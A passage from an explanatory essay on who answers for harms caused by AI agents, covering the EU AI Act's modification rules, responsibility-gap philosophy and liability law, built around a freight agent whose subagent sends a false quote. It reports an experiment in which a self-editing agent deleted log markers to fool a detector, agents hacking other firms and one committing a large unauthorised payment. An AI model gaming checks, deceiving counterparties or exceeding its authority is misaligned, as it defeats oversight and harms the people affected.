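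Whether this is enough depends on how specifically a provider has to foresee a change. "The agent may write scripts that pass these tests" limits what the agent can change, while "The agent may adapt its methods to achieve its goals" would allow nearly anything. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, which gives firms a reason to prefer the vaguer sentence. Regulators should accept a broad description only when it comes with tests that could stop a change.

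### The compute threshold for modified models

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose *model*, rather than a *system*, can also become the provider of the modified version. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 18, 2025, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than one third of the computing operations that went into training the original model.

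If the company can't find out how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations if that model poses systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ otherwise. A company that passes the threshold has a model provider's duties only for its modification. Schnurr's June 2026 paper still cites the July 2025 guidelines.

In step 6 of the freight example, the agent fine-tunes a small model on records of past negotiations. Suppose the model has 3 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens (the word-like pieces that models divide text into). A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token.

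- Original training: 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²³ operations.
- Threshold: one third of that, or 6 × 10²² operations.
- The agent's fine-tuning: if it goes three times through 50,000 records of 1,000 tokens each, it trains on 1.5 × 10⁸ tokens. That takes 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁸) = 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The agent would have to repeat this training about 22,000 times to reach the threshold. Because the model stays the same size, that would take at least a third as much text as the original developer used, or over 3 trillion tokens, and no freight company has that much text in its negotiation records.

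Even a company that passed the threshold might escape the duties if it used the modified model only internally. According to Schnurr, the Act's recitals exempt such use if it isn't essential to a product or service for others, doesn't affect people's rights and doesn't involve a model with systemic risk. A freight company could struggle to tell whether negotiating with carriers is "essential" to delivering its customers' goods.

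One advantage of the threshold is that a company can usually estimate its training compute before it starts. But compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes. Qi and colleagues' 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* showed that fine-tuning on only ten examples, for less than $0.20, could undo safety training in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Yew and colleagues cite other work that criticises the Act's use of compute to define general-purpose models as a "gameable proxy measure".

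Changes to prompts, memory and tools don't count under a measure based on training compute, because they use none. Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that an agent's autonomy comes mainly from the software around the model: the loop it runs in, its permissions and its access to other systems. They contrast a very advanced model that only generates text with a smaller, older one that can act because it runs in a loop and can write to a database. If the software firm gave its agent access to the distributor's bank account, the agent would become much more dangerous while its training compute stayed the same.

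The threshold is supposed to identify new models, so this isn't exactly a flaw in it. The Act's rules for systems are supposed to cover other changes, but they require a new assessment only for high-risk systems. A change to an ordinary agent's tools or memory can therefore fall outside both.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how far an agent can change without any change to its weights. The researchers built a coding agent that edits its own scaffold. The agent looked at tasks it had failed, proposed a change to its own code and produced a new version of itself. The researchers' software tested each new version on programming problems and archived the working ones as starting points for later versions.

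After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying model stayed the same throughout, but the agent had given itself better tools for editing files and a way to produce several solutions and choose among them.

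In a side experiment relevant to the logging requirement, the researchers asked the system to stop an agent from pretending to have used tools that it hadn't used. They detected this using markers in the agent's logs. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the detector no longer found anything, although the researchers had told it not to change them. An agent that can edit its own scaffold may also be able to edit the records that a provider needs to trace its drift. Providers should therefore keep the logs somewhere the agent can't change them.

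Agents can also update weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model with 7 billion parameters write its own training material about a passage of text. They fine-tuned the model on that material, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text again. It answered 47.0% correctly, compared with 33.5% when they fine-tuned it on the passage alone. But as the model learned from more passages, it did worse on earlier ones, so updates meant to add knowledge also changed its behaviour in ways nobody intended.

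This model's original training used about 18 trillion tokens, so someone modifying it would need to train it on around 6 trillion more to reach the Commission's threshold. The updates in the experiment used far fewer.

Both were research projects run under the researchers' control, and neither shows how often agents in commercial use change themselves. But simpler forms of self-modification already exist outside the laboratory, such as agents that can edit their own skill files.

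### Three tests for the freight agent's changes

At least three tests could determine whether an agent's act has changed the agent enough to count as development: whether its weights changed, whether the change lasts beyond the run, or whether the provider foresaw the change. The table applies each test to the driver-hiring version of the agent, assuming it took the same steps as the original.

| What the agent does | Did weights change? | Does the change last? | Did the provider foresee it? |
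|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2: connects a rate-comparison tool that nobody had listed | No | Only if the connection stays in place for later runs | Not this tool, though perhaps that the agent would connect tools |
| Step 3: saves a script that sorts quotes | No | Yes | Only if the firm planned for saved scripts |
| Step 6: fine-tunes a small model | Yes | Yes, if the agent keeps using the model | Probably not |

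If the agent connects the tool once and then drops it, this looks like use, because the firm built an agent that could connect tools and the agent is the same after the run. If the connection stays and the tool's prices start to influence which drivers get work, the system has changed. That change would be a substantial modification if the firm hadn't planned for it and it affected, say, the accuracy of the rankings.

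The script is a stronger candidate for development because later runs start with it. If it puts drivers without a previous quote at the bottom of the list, every new driver is at a disadvantage until someone finds the script, and the firm's original tests do not cover this. But if the firm had planned for scripts and required each to pass a test for fair ranking, the script would either have failed the test or been part of the approved design.

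Fine-tuning is the clearest case of development. The agent has made a new component by training a model on data that the firm never examined, and has started using it. The driver-hiring agent would probably need a new assessment if the new model affected the rankings. But the fine-tuning uses far less compute than the threshold, so nobody would become the provider of a new general-purpose model.

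Whether an agent's weights changed is easy to check, because a provider can compare two files. But this test would count trivial fine-tuning as development and exclude the saved script, along with every improvement that Zhang and colleagues' agent made to itself.

Whether a change lasts is a better guide to whether the system has changed at all. It distinguishes the script from a one-off choice, and drift from ordinary variation. It can't show whether the change matters, since a note of a driver's new phone number lasts as long as a biased script. It also doesn't cover the false quote in step 5, which harmed a carrier without changing the agent.

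Asking what the provider foresaw comes closest to the purpose of an assessment, which is to give someone a reason to trust the product. This question fits best after the one about lasting change, once it is clear that the agent is different and the remaining issue is whether anyone had assessed that difference. But answering it requires a written assessment. The firm has no duty to write one for the ordinary freight agent, so a regulator that found the saved script would have no approved version of the agent to compare it with.

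## Whether agents create accountability gaps

In the freight example, the subagent's false quote cost a carrier money but didn't change the agent. Rules about modified systems therefore don't help the carrier, which wants someone to answer for the loss. An *accountability gap* is a harm for which no one can fairly, or in practice, be made to answer. Some philosophers and lawyers think AI agents create such gaps.

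### The argument that no one is responsible

The best-known argument is more than twenty years old. Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, published *The responsibility gap* in 2004. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone usually meets this condition. It is the operator if the machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer if it doesn't.
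3. A machine that learns while it runs can behave in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the operator could predict or control.
4. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible for that behaviour.
5. The machine can't be responsible either, because it isn't a moral agent.
6. So no one is responsible.

Matthias mostly takes the fifth step for granted, while *Instrumental Robots* states it openly. Matthias illustrates the second step with a candle. People who burn down their own house with a candle are responsible because everyone knows how candles behave, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A manual passes control to the user by describing what the product will do, and for a candle, common knowledge serves as the manual.

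For the third step, Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own program since it was installed. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. He also doesn't think a human supervisor would solve the problem, because the machine may have more information than the supervisor or act too fast for the supervisor to follow.

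Most of today's agents don't learn in quite this way, because their weights stay fixed while they work. But a manual suits them even less than it suits the lift, because no manual could list everything a purchasing agent might do when a manager tells it to cut freight costs by 8%.

The argument's weak point is how much foresight it requires for responsibility. People rarely need to foresee the details of a harm to be responsible for it. A courier who speeds through a village and hits a cyclist is responsible even without knowing the cyclist would be there. The software firm couldn't have known that this subagent would quote this price to this carrier, but it could have known that a language model negotiating prices would sometimes give false ones.

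Matthias rejects statistical knowledge of this kind because it doesn't guarantee that a particular machine won't make an error. That standard seems too high, since no manufacturer can meet it. He also concedes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point". For the carrier it is close to the main point, which is whether someone was careless in selling the agent or setting it to work.

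### Replies to Matthias

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman groups responses to responsibility gaps by whether the writers doubt that the gaps exist, accept them without much concern, or worry about them. Tigard, one of the doubters, argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no such gap. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* accepts that gaps occur but attributes them to fragmented institutions, where many people design, train, deploy and govern an AI system, often without clear rules about who answers for what.

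Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI makes too many people responsible, not too few. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck. He owes the parents an explanation and an assurance that he took care. Kiener calls this being *answerable*. People are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it, and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

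Many people meet this test when an AI system does damage. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a self-driving car's software, which sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the owner, has bought fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on slick surfaces. The car crashes, though neither the software nor the tyres would have caused this alone. Carol and Dan both owe the victims an explanation, and so do any testers, designers or consultants who contributed.

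Kiener accepts that this creates a new problem, because it isn't feasible to hold so many people to account, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He argues that a fair system for demanding answers might make blame unnecessary, except where the answers reveal fault. That may be right, but an explanation doesn't compensate the carrier for its loss, and Kiener distinguishes answerability from legal liability.

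Another reply is that someone can accept responsibility before anything happens. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) responds to a dilemma raised by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. If an autonomous military robot attacks soldiers who are surrendering, it is irrational to blame the robot, which can't suffer punishment, and unfair to blame a person who had no part in its decision. Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which someone of high rank agrees in advance to answer for whatever the robots do, in exchange for the prestige of the office. They argue that informed consent makes this fair, whereas blaming someone who hadn't consented would be scapegoating.

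The distributor's managing director could likewise accept responsibility for the purchasing agent before anyone switched it on. Kiener argues that people who do this were already answerable, along with many others, so the declaration only makes it fair to single them out. This is a reply to the objection that people can't make themselves responsible just by declaring that they are. The manager arguably did something similar without signing anything, by setting the agent to work and letting it choose its methods.

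But the consent has to be free and informed. An employee who must sign to keep a job hasn't consented freely, and someone who doesn't know that the agent may lie hasn't given informed consent to answer for its lies.

Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option has a serious moral downside, and leaving the choice to a machine can spare people some of the burden. This might apply to deciding which patient gets the last hospital bed. His argument gives the carrier no reason to tolerate a false quote, because the distributor didn't face a tragic choice.

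### Four kinds of gap

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but it helps to separate at least four kinds of gap:

- **Moral:** no one is blameworthy for the harm, although it is the kind of harm for which someone ought to be.
- **Legal:** no legal rule makes any person or company pay for the harm or face a penalty.
- **Evidential:** no one can show what caused the harm, or who was behind it, well enough to hold anyone to account.
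- **Preventive:** before the harm happened, no one had both a duty to stop it and the power to do so.

The moral definition needs its second half because, as Kiener points out, no one is responsible for the movements of the planets, and nobody thinks of that as a gap.

Many crimes require criminal intent, which can leave a legal gap when an agent chooses its own actions. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers a user who gives an agent a lawful goal, which the agent pursues by committing a crime. The user had no criminal intent, and the law doesn't recognise an AI system as capable of it. The agent may also have hired people online to do the physical work without telling them what it was for, so they may lack intent too. Agents can already hire people through RentAHuman, a site where one agent asked for someone to meet its user at a door in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi.

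It is less clear how often the law leaves no one liable for an agent's actions. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reported that the law did not clearly establish who was liable after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) identifies essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. But unclear law does not necessarily leave a gap, because a court may decide that an existing rule applies, including one that attributes an agent's act to a company.

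The attack on the Matplotlib maintainer left an evidential gap while no one knew who was running the agent. The Hugging Face breach also left one until OpenAI identified the models involved as its own.

Closing one gap can leave another open. A law that makes the distributor pay for any damage its agent does closes the legal gap, but there may still be no one who deserves blame, and the carrier still has to prove that the agent caused the loss. Complete logs might show exactly how the agent came to send a false price, but also that everyone involved had taken reasonable care. If a director accepts responsibility in advance, the carrier has someone to hold accountable, but the director gains no power to stop a false message.

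One gap can also widen another. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) warn that people who can escape blame have less incentive to prevent harm. They also criticise "legal solutionism", the hope that new liability rules are enough without changes in moral and social practice.

Their four gaps are somewhat different. One is a gap in culpability, which is close to the moral gap above. Another is a lack of the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm. The other two are gaps in explanation, one between individuals and one between public bodies and the citizens they answer to. A business owner misled about tips by New York's MyCity chatbot might care most about an explanation from the city. Two companies in a dispute over money would probably care more about whether anyone can prove what happened.

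### Many hands

Accountability gaps are most likely when many people contribute to a harm and none of them is clearly accountable for it. Scholars have written about this *problem of many hands* since at least 1980, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that bureaucracies and corporations had it long before AI.

Agents make accountability gaps worse partly because the knowledge needed to foresee a harm is split among companies. The laboratory may know from its tests that its model sometimes invents facts to reach a target, but not that a distributor will use the model to bargain with carriers. The distributor knows about the bargaining but can't inspect the model. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* describes a similar split in hospitals. The developer never saw the patient, the clinician may not understand how the model produced its advice, and the hospital may lack the expertise to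 evaluate the system it bought.

Each company can then blame the other, and both can be telling the truth. The laboratory didn't know how the distributor would use its model, and the distributor didn't know how the model would behave. But together they knew enough to expect a false quote. Matthias's argument assumes that no one could have foreseen the outcome, whereas these companies could have if they had shared what they knew. A law or contract can require them to share it.

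Matthias has since emphasized corporate power more. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that companies get enough of the information they need under the EU's AI Act. Companies further down the supply chain are supposed to manage risks using information from their suppliers, but it may arrive too late or be too general to help with an agent. The companies that provide an agent's tools often count as neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act relies mainly on their contracts with providers of high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that a central body such as the EU's AI Office pool what companies already report, because no single company can see how several agents interact.

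Agents also bring in more parties while they run, as the freight agent did when it connected a tool and started a subagent. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* predicts that if clinics adopt multi-agent systems, questions about which step went wrong, what the logs recorded and when a person should have stepped in will multiply with every handover between agents. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, a review of 21 publications, uses the phrase "compound opacity" for results that emerge from exchanges that even the developers may be unable to follow. Both works are about healthcare, but the freight example has the same structure.

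One remedy is to assign responsibilities in advance. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* proposes giving each of six tasks a named owner before a hospital starts using a model, including checking its outputs, detecting harm and maintaining the audit trail. Naming owners can close a preventive gap, but only if each owner is able to carry out the task.

### Blaming the nearest person

If an agent's owner can't control what it does, someone with little control over the outcome is likely to take all the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The legal scholar Melanie Fink calls such a person a "liability sponge."

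*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes a drone that is clearing a room, judges in a split second that someone is an enemy fighter, and kills them. The commander is nominally in charge but will often be unable to check the drone's judgment in time, so it would be unfair to hold the commander fully responsible. More time doesn't always help. *A metaphysical account of agency for technology governance* points out that a human operator can be alert and step in sensibly, but can also get tired or lose concentration.

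The same could happen in an office. Suppose the distributor requires the manager to approve every message the subagent sends. If the subagent sends 20 messages to each of 60 carriers and the manager spends a minute on each message, the checking takes 20 hours. The manager would also have to look up the rival's rates to notice a false price. Kolt expects conventional monitoring to be ineffective for agents that work at superhuman speed and scale. The manager would probably start approving messages without reading them properly.

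The false quote would then go out with the manager's approval on record. The preventive gap would remain even though a named person had approved the message, because the manager would have had a duty to stop false quotes but no realistic way to do so. The software firm would also have less reason to build an automatic price check, since the manager would take the blame.

The Kiro outage at Amazon is a harder case. Whoever set the agent's permissions controlled them, so Amazon may be partly right to call the outage "user error". But if the outage was foreseeable, the people who let engineers work without a second person's approval share the blame.

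It is fair to blame supervisors only to the extent that they could have known what the agent was doing and had a real chance to stop it. This test comes from the first step of Matthias's argument, and it is useful even to people who reject his conclusion.

### The false freight quote

The table applies the four gaps to step 5 of the freight example. The last two columns show the effect of keeping complete logs and of giving the software firm a duty to check prices.

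| Gap | Is it real in step 5? | With complete logs | With a duty to check prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Probably not | Easier to tell who was careless | A firm that ignored the duty would be to blame |
| Legal | Possibly | Remains | Closes for the carrier only if it can sue over a breach |
| Evidential | Yes | Mostly disappears | Remains, unless the duty includes keeping records |
| Preventive | Yes | Remains | Disappears for false prices, but not for all deception |

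No person intended to deceive the carrier, so no one is to blame for lying, but people can still be to blame for carelessness. Companies that sell agents know that language models sometimes state falsehoods, yet the software firm let the subagent send prices without checking them against the tool's results. The manager also set a target without asking for any checks.

A moral gap would arise only if every company had taken all reasonable precautions. Matthias accepts that society sometimes bears the cost of an accident that is nobody's fault, such as the loss of a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. The false quote would then have come about by a similar accident, but it affected the carrier as a deliberate lie would have, and the distributor kept the savings. These seem good reasons for the distributor to repay the carrier even if no one deserves blame.

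Whether there is a legal gap depends largely on whether courts treat the subagent's statement as the distributor's own. If they don't, the carrier may struggle to win a claim for fraud or negligence, and logs wouldn't change that. A new duty might not help the carrier either. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act gives citizens no right to sue under it, so a regulator could fine a company and the victim would still need another law to sue under.

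The evidential gap is easier to establish. The carrier may never discover that the price was false, because it can't see what its rivals charge. If it does find out, there are several possible explanations:

- The subagent made up the price.
- The main agent instructed the subagent to bluff.
- The rate-comparison tool returned an out-of-date price, in which case the agents weren't deceptive and the company behind the tool may be at fault.
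- The scaffold shortened the record of earlier steps and lost track of which price belonged to which carrier.

A log of the tool's results, the main agent's instructions and the subagent's messages would usually show which of these happened. It might not show why the model made up a price, but the carrier can prove that the statement was false without knowing the reason. The carrier needs access to the log, though, and the distributor or software firm that holds it may not want to share it.

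The preventive gap exists because several companies could have stopped the quote, but no rule specifically required any of them to check prices. The software firm is best suited to that duty because its software can compare every outgoing price with the tool's results, which the manager can't realistically do.

A price check misses subtler deception, so the accountability gap would remain in those cases. Requiring the manager to prevent every kind of deception would not make the carrier safer, because no one could reliably catch the subtler messages. The manager would still be blamed for them.

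## Attributing an agent's act to a person or company

The carrier that lost money on the false freight quote needs someone to sue. Nobody at the distributor, the software firm or the laboratory wrote the quote, so the carrier must find a legal rule that makes one of them answer for it. Courts already have rules on negligence, agency, contracts and defective products, and each reaches different people. (Some writers would make the agent itself liable, which is a separate proposal.)

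### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the carrier must prove that a defendant owed it a duty of care, was careless, and so caused a loss of a kind that the law compensates. The defendant could be any of the companies in the freight example, or the manager.

Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, describes one way to judge carelessness, the Learned Hand test, named after a US judge. A defendant is liable only if preventing the harm would have cost less than the harm was expected to cost. Suppose that one message in 10,000 contains a false price, and that each false price costs a carrier $5,000:

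- **Software firm:** its agents send 200,000 messages a year for all its customers, so the expected loss is 20 × $5,000 = $100,000. If an automatic price check would have cost $30,000 a year, the firm was careless not to build one.
- **Distributor:** its subagent sent 1,200 messages, so the expected loss is 0.12 × $5,000 = $600. If reading them all would have taken $1,000 of the manager's time, skipping that work was not careless.

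In practice the carrier would struggle to get such figures, because only the firm may know how often its agents quote false prices.

The laboratory is harder to hold liable, because the carrier would have to show that better training would have prevented this particular false quote, when it might only have made false quotes rarer. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice, under which a doctor whose carelessness deprived a patient of a chance of recovery pays for the lost chance. If careful training would have prevented 40% of false quotes, the laboratory would pay $2,000 of the carrier's $5,000 loss. But the carrier would need expert witnesses and the laboratory's records to establish the 40%.

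Defendants can also argue that they couldn't foresee the harm. One reply, which also applies to Matthias's argument, is that they need only have foreseen failures of that general kind. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that this can establish a duty of care, but thinks it doesn't help a court divide the fault between several parties.

The carrier's biggest problem is the limit on negligence claims for purely financial loss. Courts make an exception for negligent misrepresentation, where someone carelessly gives false information and another person reasonably relies on it. The exception could apply to the distributor, which dealt with the carrier through the subagent. It probably doesn't apply to the laboratory or the software firm, because neither told the carrier anything.

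The distributor would reply that no sensible carrier trusts what a customer says about a rival's prices. Courts don't always accept this argument. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had allegedly invented a higher offer from someone else. But that tenant alleged a deliberate lie, which the carrier can't do.

### Agency law

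A company can be liable for its employees' wrongful acts even if it hired and supervised them carefully. This *vicarious liability* requires an employee, a wrongful act by that employee, and a close enough connection between the act and the job. More generally, a *principal* is legally responsible for much of what an *agent* does on the principal's behalf. If a human negotiator at the distributor had invented the rival's price, the carrier would have a strong claim against the distributor, even if the managers had forbidden lying.

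An AI agent isn't an agent in this sense. *Agents Aren't Agents* explains that the relationship requires the principal to show that the agent is to act for them, the agent to consent, and the principal to keep a right of control. Software can't enter into an agreement, and it has no property to lose or licence to forfeit. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If that is right, the subagent committed no wrong of its own for which the distributor could be vicariously liable.

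*Agents Aren't Agents* argues that legal personhood for software wouldn't solve the attribution problem, because a legal agent owes undivided loyalty to its principal, while an AI agent follows rules from the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the product's developer and the user. An AI agent that obeyed only the user would also carry out illegal instructions.

However, the company that provides an AI agent can be a legal agent. In the paper's example, a literary agency uses AI to pitch a new author's book to publishers. The agency is the author's legal agent and is responsible for everything its software does. Similarly, if the software firm negotiated with carriers as a service, it could be the distributor's legal agent, and the carrier might be able to sue both companies. If the distributor runs the software itself, the firm is only a supplier, even if the instruction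 and the lie are the same.

Yao would adapt the rules on employers' liability for their employees' acts. An employer remains liable for a *detour*, a minor departure from the job, but not for a *frolic*, in which the employee goes off on personal business. Yao applies this distinction to an AI agent that changes its subgoals without checking with the user, and would combine it with strict product liability for the developer. The agent's log would show where it had departed from its task.

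The false quote looks more like a detour, because it served the distributor's aim of cheaper freight, and employers are generally liable for staff who lie to get a better price. The analogy also puts victims at a disadvantage. The victim of a human employee's frolic can still sue the employee, but if a court decided that an AI agent was on a frolic, the victim could sue only the developer, which may owe nothing for a purely financial loss.

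### Contracts

Contract law has dealt with automated transactions for decades. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that lets "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. In their comments, the drafters foresaw programs that would learn and rewrite their own instructions, and suggested that courts could adapt the definition of "electronic agent" to cover them. The distributor therefore can't escape a freight contract just because nobody there read it.

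The law is less clear when an agent exceeds its instructions. The E-SIGN Act, a federal law from 2000, protects a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but it doesn't define when an action is attributable.

Yao recounts a case that the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. When he said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

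If the agent were human, a court could ask whether Heyneman had given the organisers reason to believe that the agent had authority to agree to the sponsorship. Yao asks whether such a payment was part of a plan that Heyneman shared, or something the agent chose without consulting him. Yao's question protects the user. The court's question seems better suited to commerce because it protects the other side, who can't see the user's instructions, while the user can often set a spending limit.

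Contract law may also give the carrier its best remedy. In the US and England, a party can usually cancel a contract if an important false statement by the other side led it to agree, even if the other side believed the statement. The carrier would need a court to treat the subagent's statement as the distributor's. In England it could also claim damages under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, unless the distributor proved that it had reasonable grounds to believe the quote. But cancelling the contract can't undo deliveries already made, and the carrier has no contract with the laboratory or the software firm.

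### Defective products

Product liability is the most direct way to hold the companies that make agents liable. In the US, a maker is liable for a *manufacturing defect*, such as a faulty sensor, even if it was not at fault. For a *design defect*, the victim generally has to show that the maker could reasonably have made the product safer. Herbosch explains that courts usually treat harmful AI outputs as design defects because the outputs result from training, so victims face many of the same difficulties as in a negligence claim. Makers must also warn users about risks, but a complex system's risks are hard to explain fully.

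US courts haven't fully settled whether software is a product, although in 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Even if software is a product, courts generally don't allow such claims for purely financial loss.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends to AI and other software, as the law firm Covington (2025) explains, and makes manufacturers liable for defects regardless of fault. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

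Suppose someone buys an agent for a home computer and tells it to free up space, and it deletes the family photos. The directive covers the loss of personal data, so the buyer could claim compensation from the maker. Makers can often defend themselves by showing that a product had no defect when they sold it. Under the directive, this defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a needed safety update, and that source was within the *manufacturer's control*. A maker keeps control as long as it can supply updates, so the agent's maker couldn't avoid liability by showing that an update introduced the defect after the sale.

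Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after the sale. According to one of the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. The home agent's maker would therefore gain little by proving that the agent wrote the deleting script itself months after the sale.

Someone other than the original maker can become liable as a manufacturer by *substantially modifying* a product outside that maker's control and then supplying it or putting it into service. Where product-safety law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment didn't foresee, and it must create a hazard or make one worse. A company that downloaded an agent, removed the step where it asks before deleting files and sold the result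 would probably qualify as a manufacturer. If an agent substantially changes itself by learning, a recital treats the changed product as newly on the market from the date of the change. An agent sold in 2025 might therefore come under the new rules if it later changed itself in this way.

The laboratory can also be liable, because the directive makes the maker of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the product. But only natural persons can claim, and the directive excludes purely financial loss, so the freight carrier, a company whose loss is purely financial, cannot claim.

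The new rules apply to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The original text gave December 9, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a correction moved the date a day earlier, and Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* also gives December 8. The 27 member states have until December 9 to change their own laws. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had made no known public progress. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim usually can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

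National laws will also differ. A maker can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect when it released the product, but Finland will continue to exclude this defence. Courts can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, and the Finnish and Swedish drafts seem to make these presumptions easier to obtain. Courts will also be able to order companies to disclose evidence in an understandable form, which could help someone whose only evidence is a long agent log.

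CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also implement the directive. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 still applies in the rest of the UK. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation on reforming this law for the digital age runs until January 14, 2027.

### Rules against blaming the agent

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It said that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. This was wrong, and Air Canada refused the refund.

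Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot gave. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

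The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case was simpler than one about an agent. The chatbot was on the company's own website and gave information about the company's policy. The tribunal didn't have to decide whether a company is responsible for software that contacts a stranger and takes steps nobody expected, or whether the chatbot's maker should share the cost.

California has made the same idea law. AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The defendant can't argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the California Federation of Labor Unions among the bill's supporters, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet as its opponents.

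Because the rule covers developers, modifiers and users alike, a court can apply it without deciding where development ends. But the rule only prevents defendants from arguing that the agent acted by itself. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame another person or company. In the freight example, the laboratory could argue that it had no way to foresee the quote and that the software firm should have checked prices. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

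UK regulators have taken a similar position. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is made up of the regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* summarises the forum's March 2026 paper as saying that no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence. In October, Richard Nevinson of the data protection regulator said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as reported by Stan (2026) in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*.

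On October 30, the four regulators published a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. They followed it on November 16 with a letter to ministers setting out what they expect of firms bringing such agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

Personal agents work for individuals, so the statement isn't mainly about a distributor's purchasing agent. Regulators can act against companies that break the rules they enforce, but a carrier that wants damages would normally have to go to court. English judges may get some help from a draft legal statement on harm caused by AI. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* reports that the draft covers professional negligence, defamation and negligent misstatement, the last of which is closest to the carrier's claim.

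### Lawsuits instead of new rules

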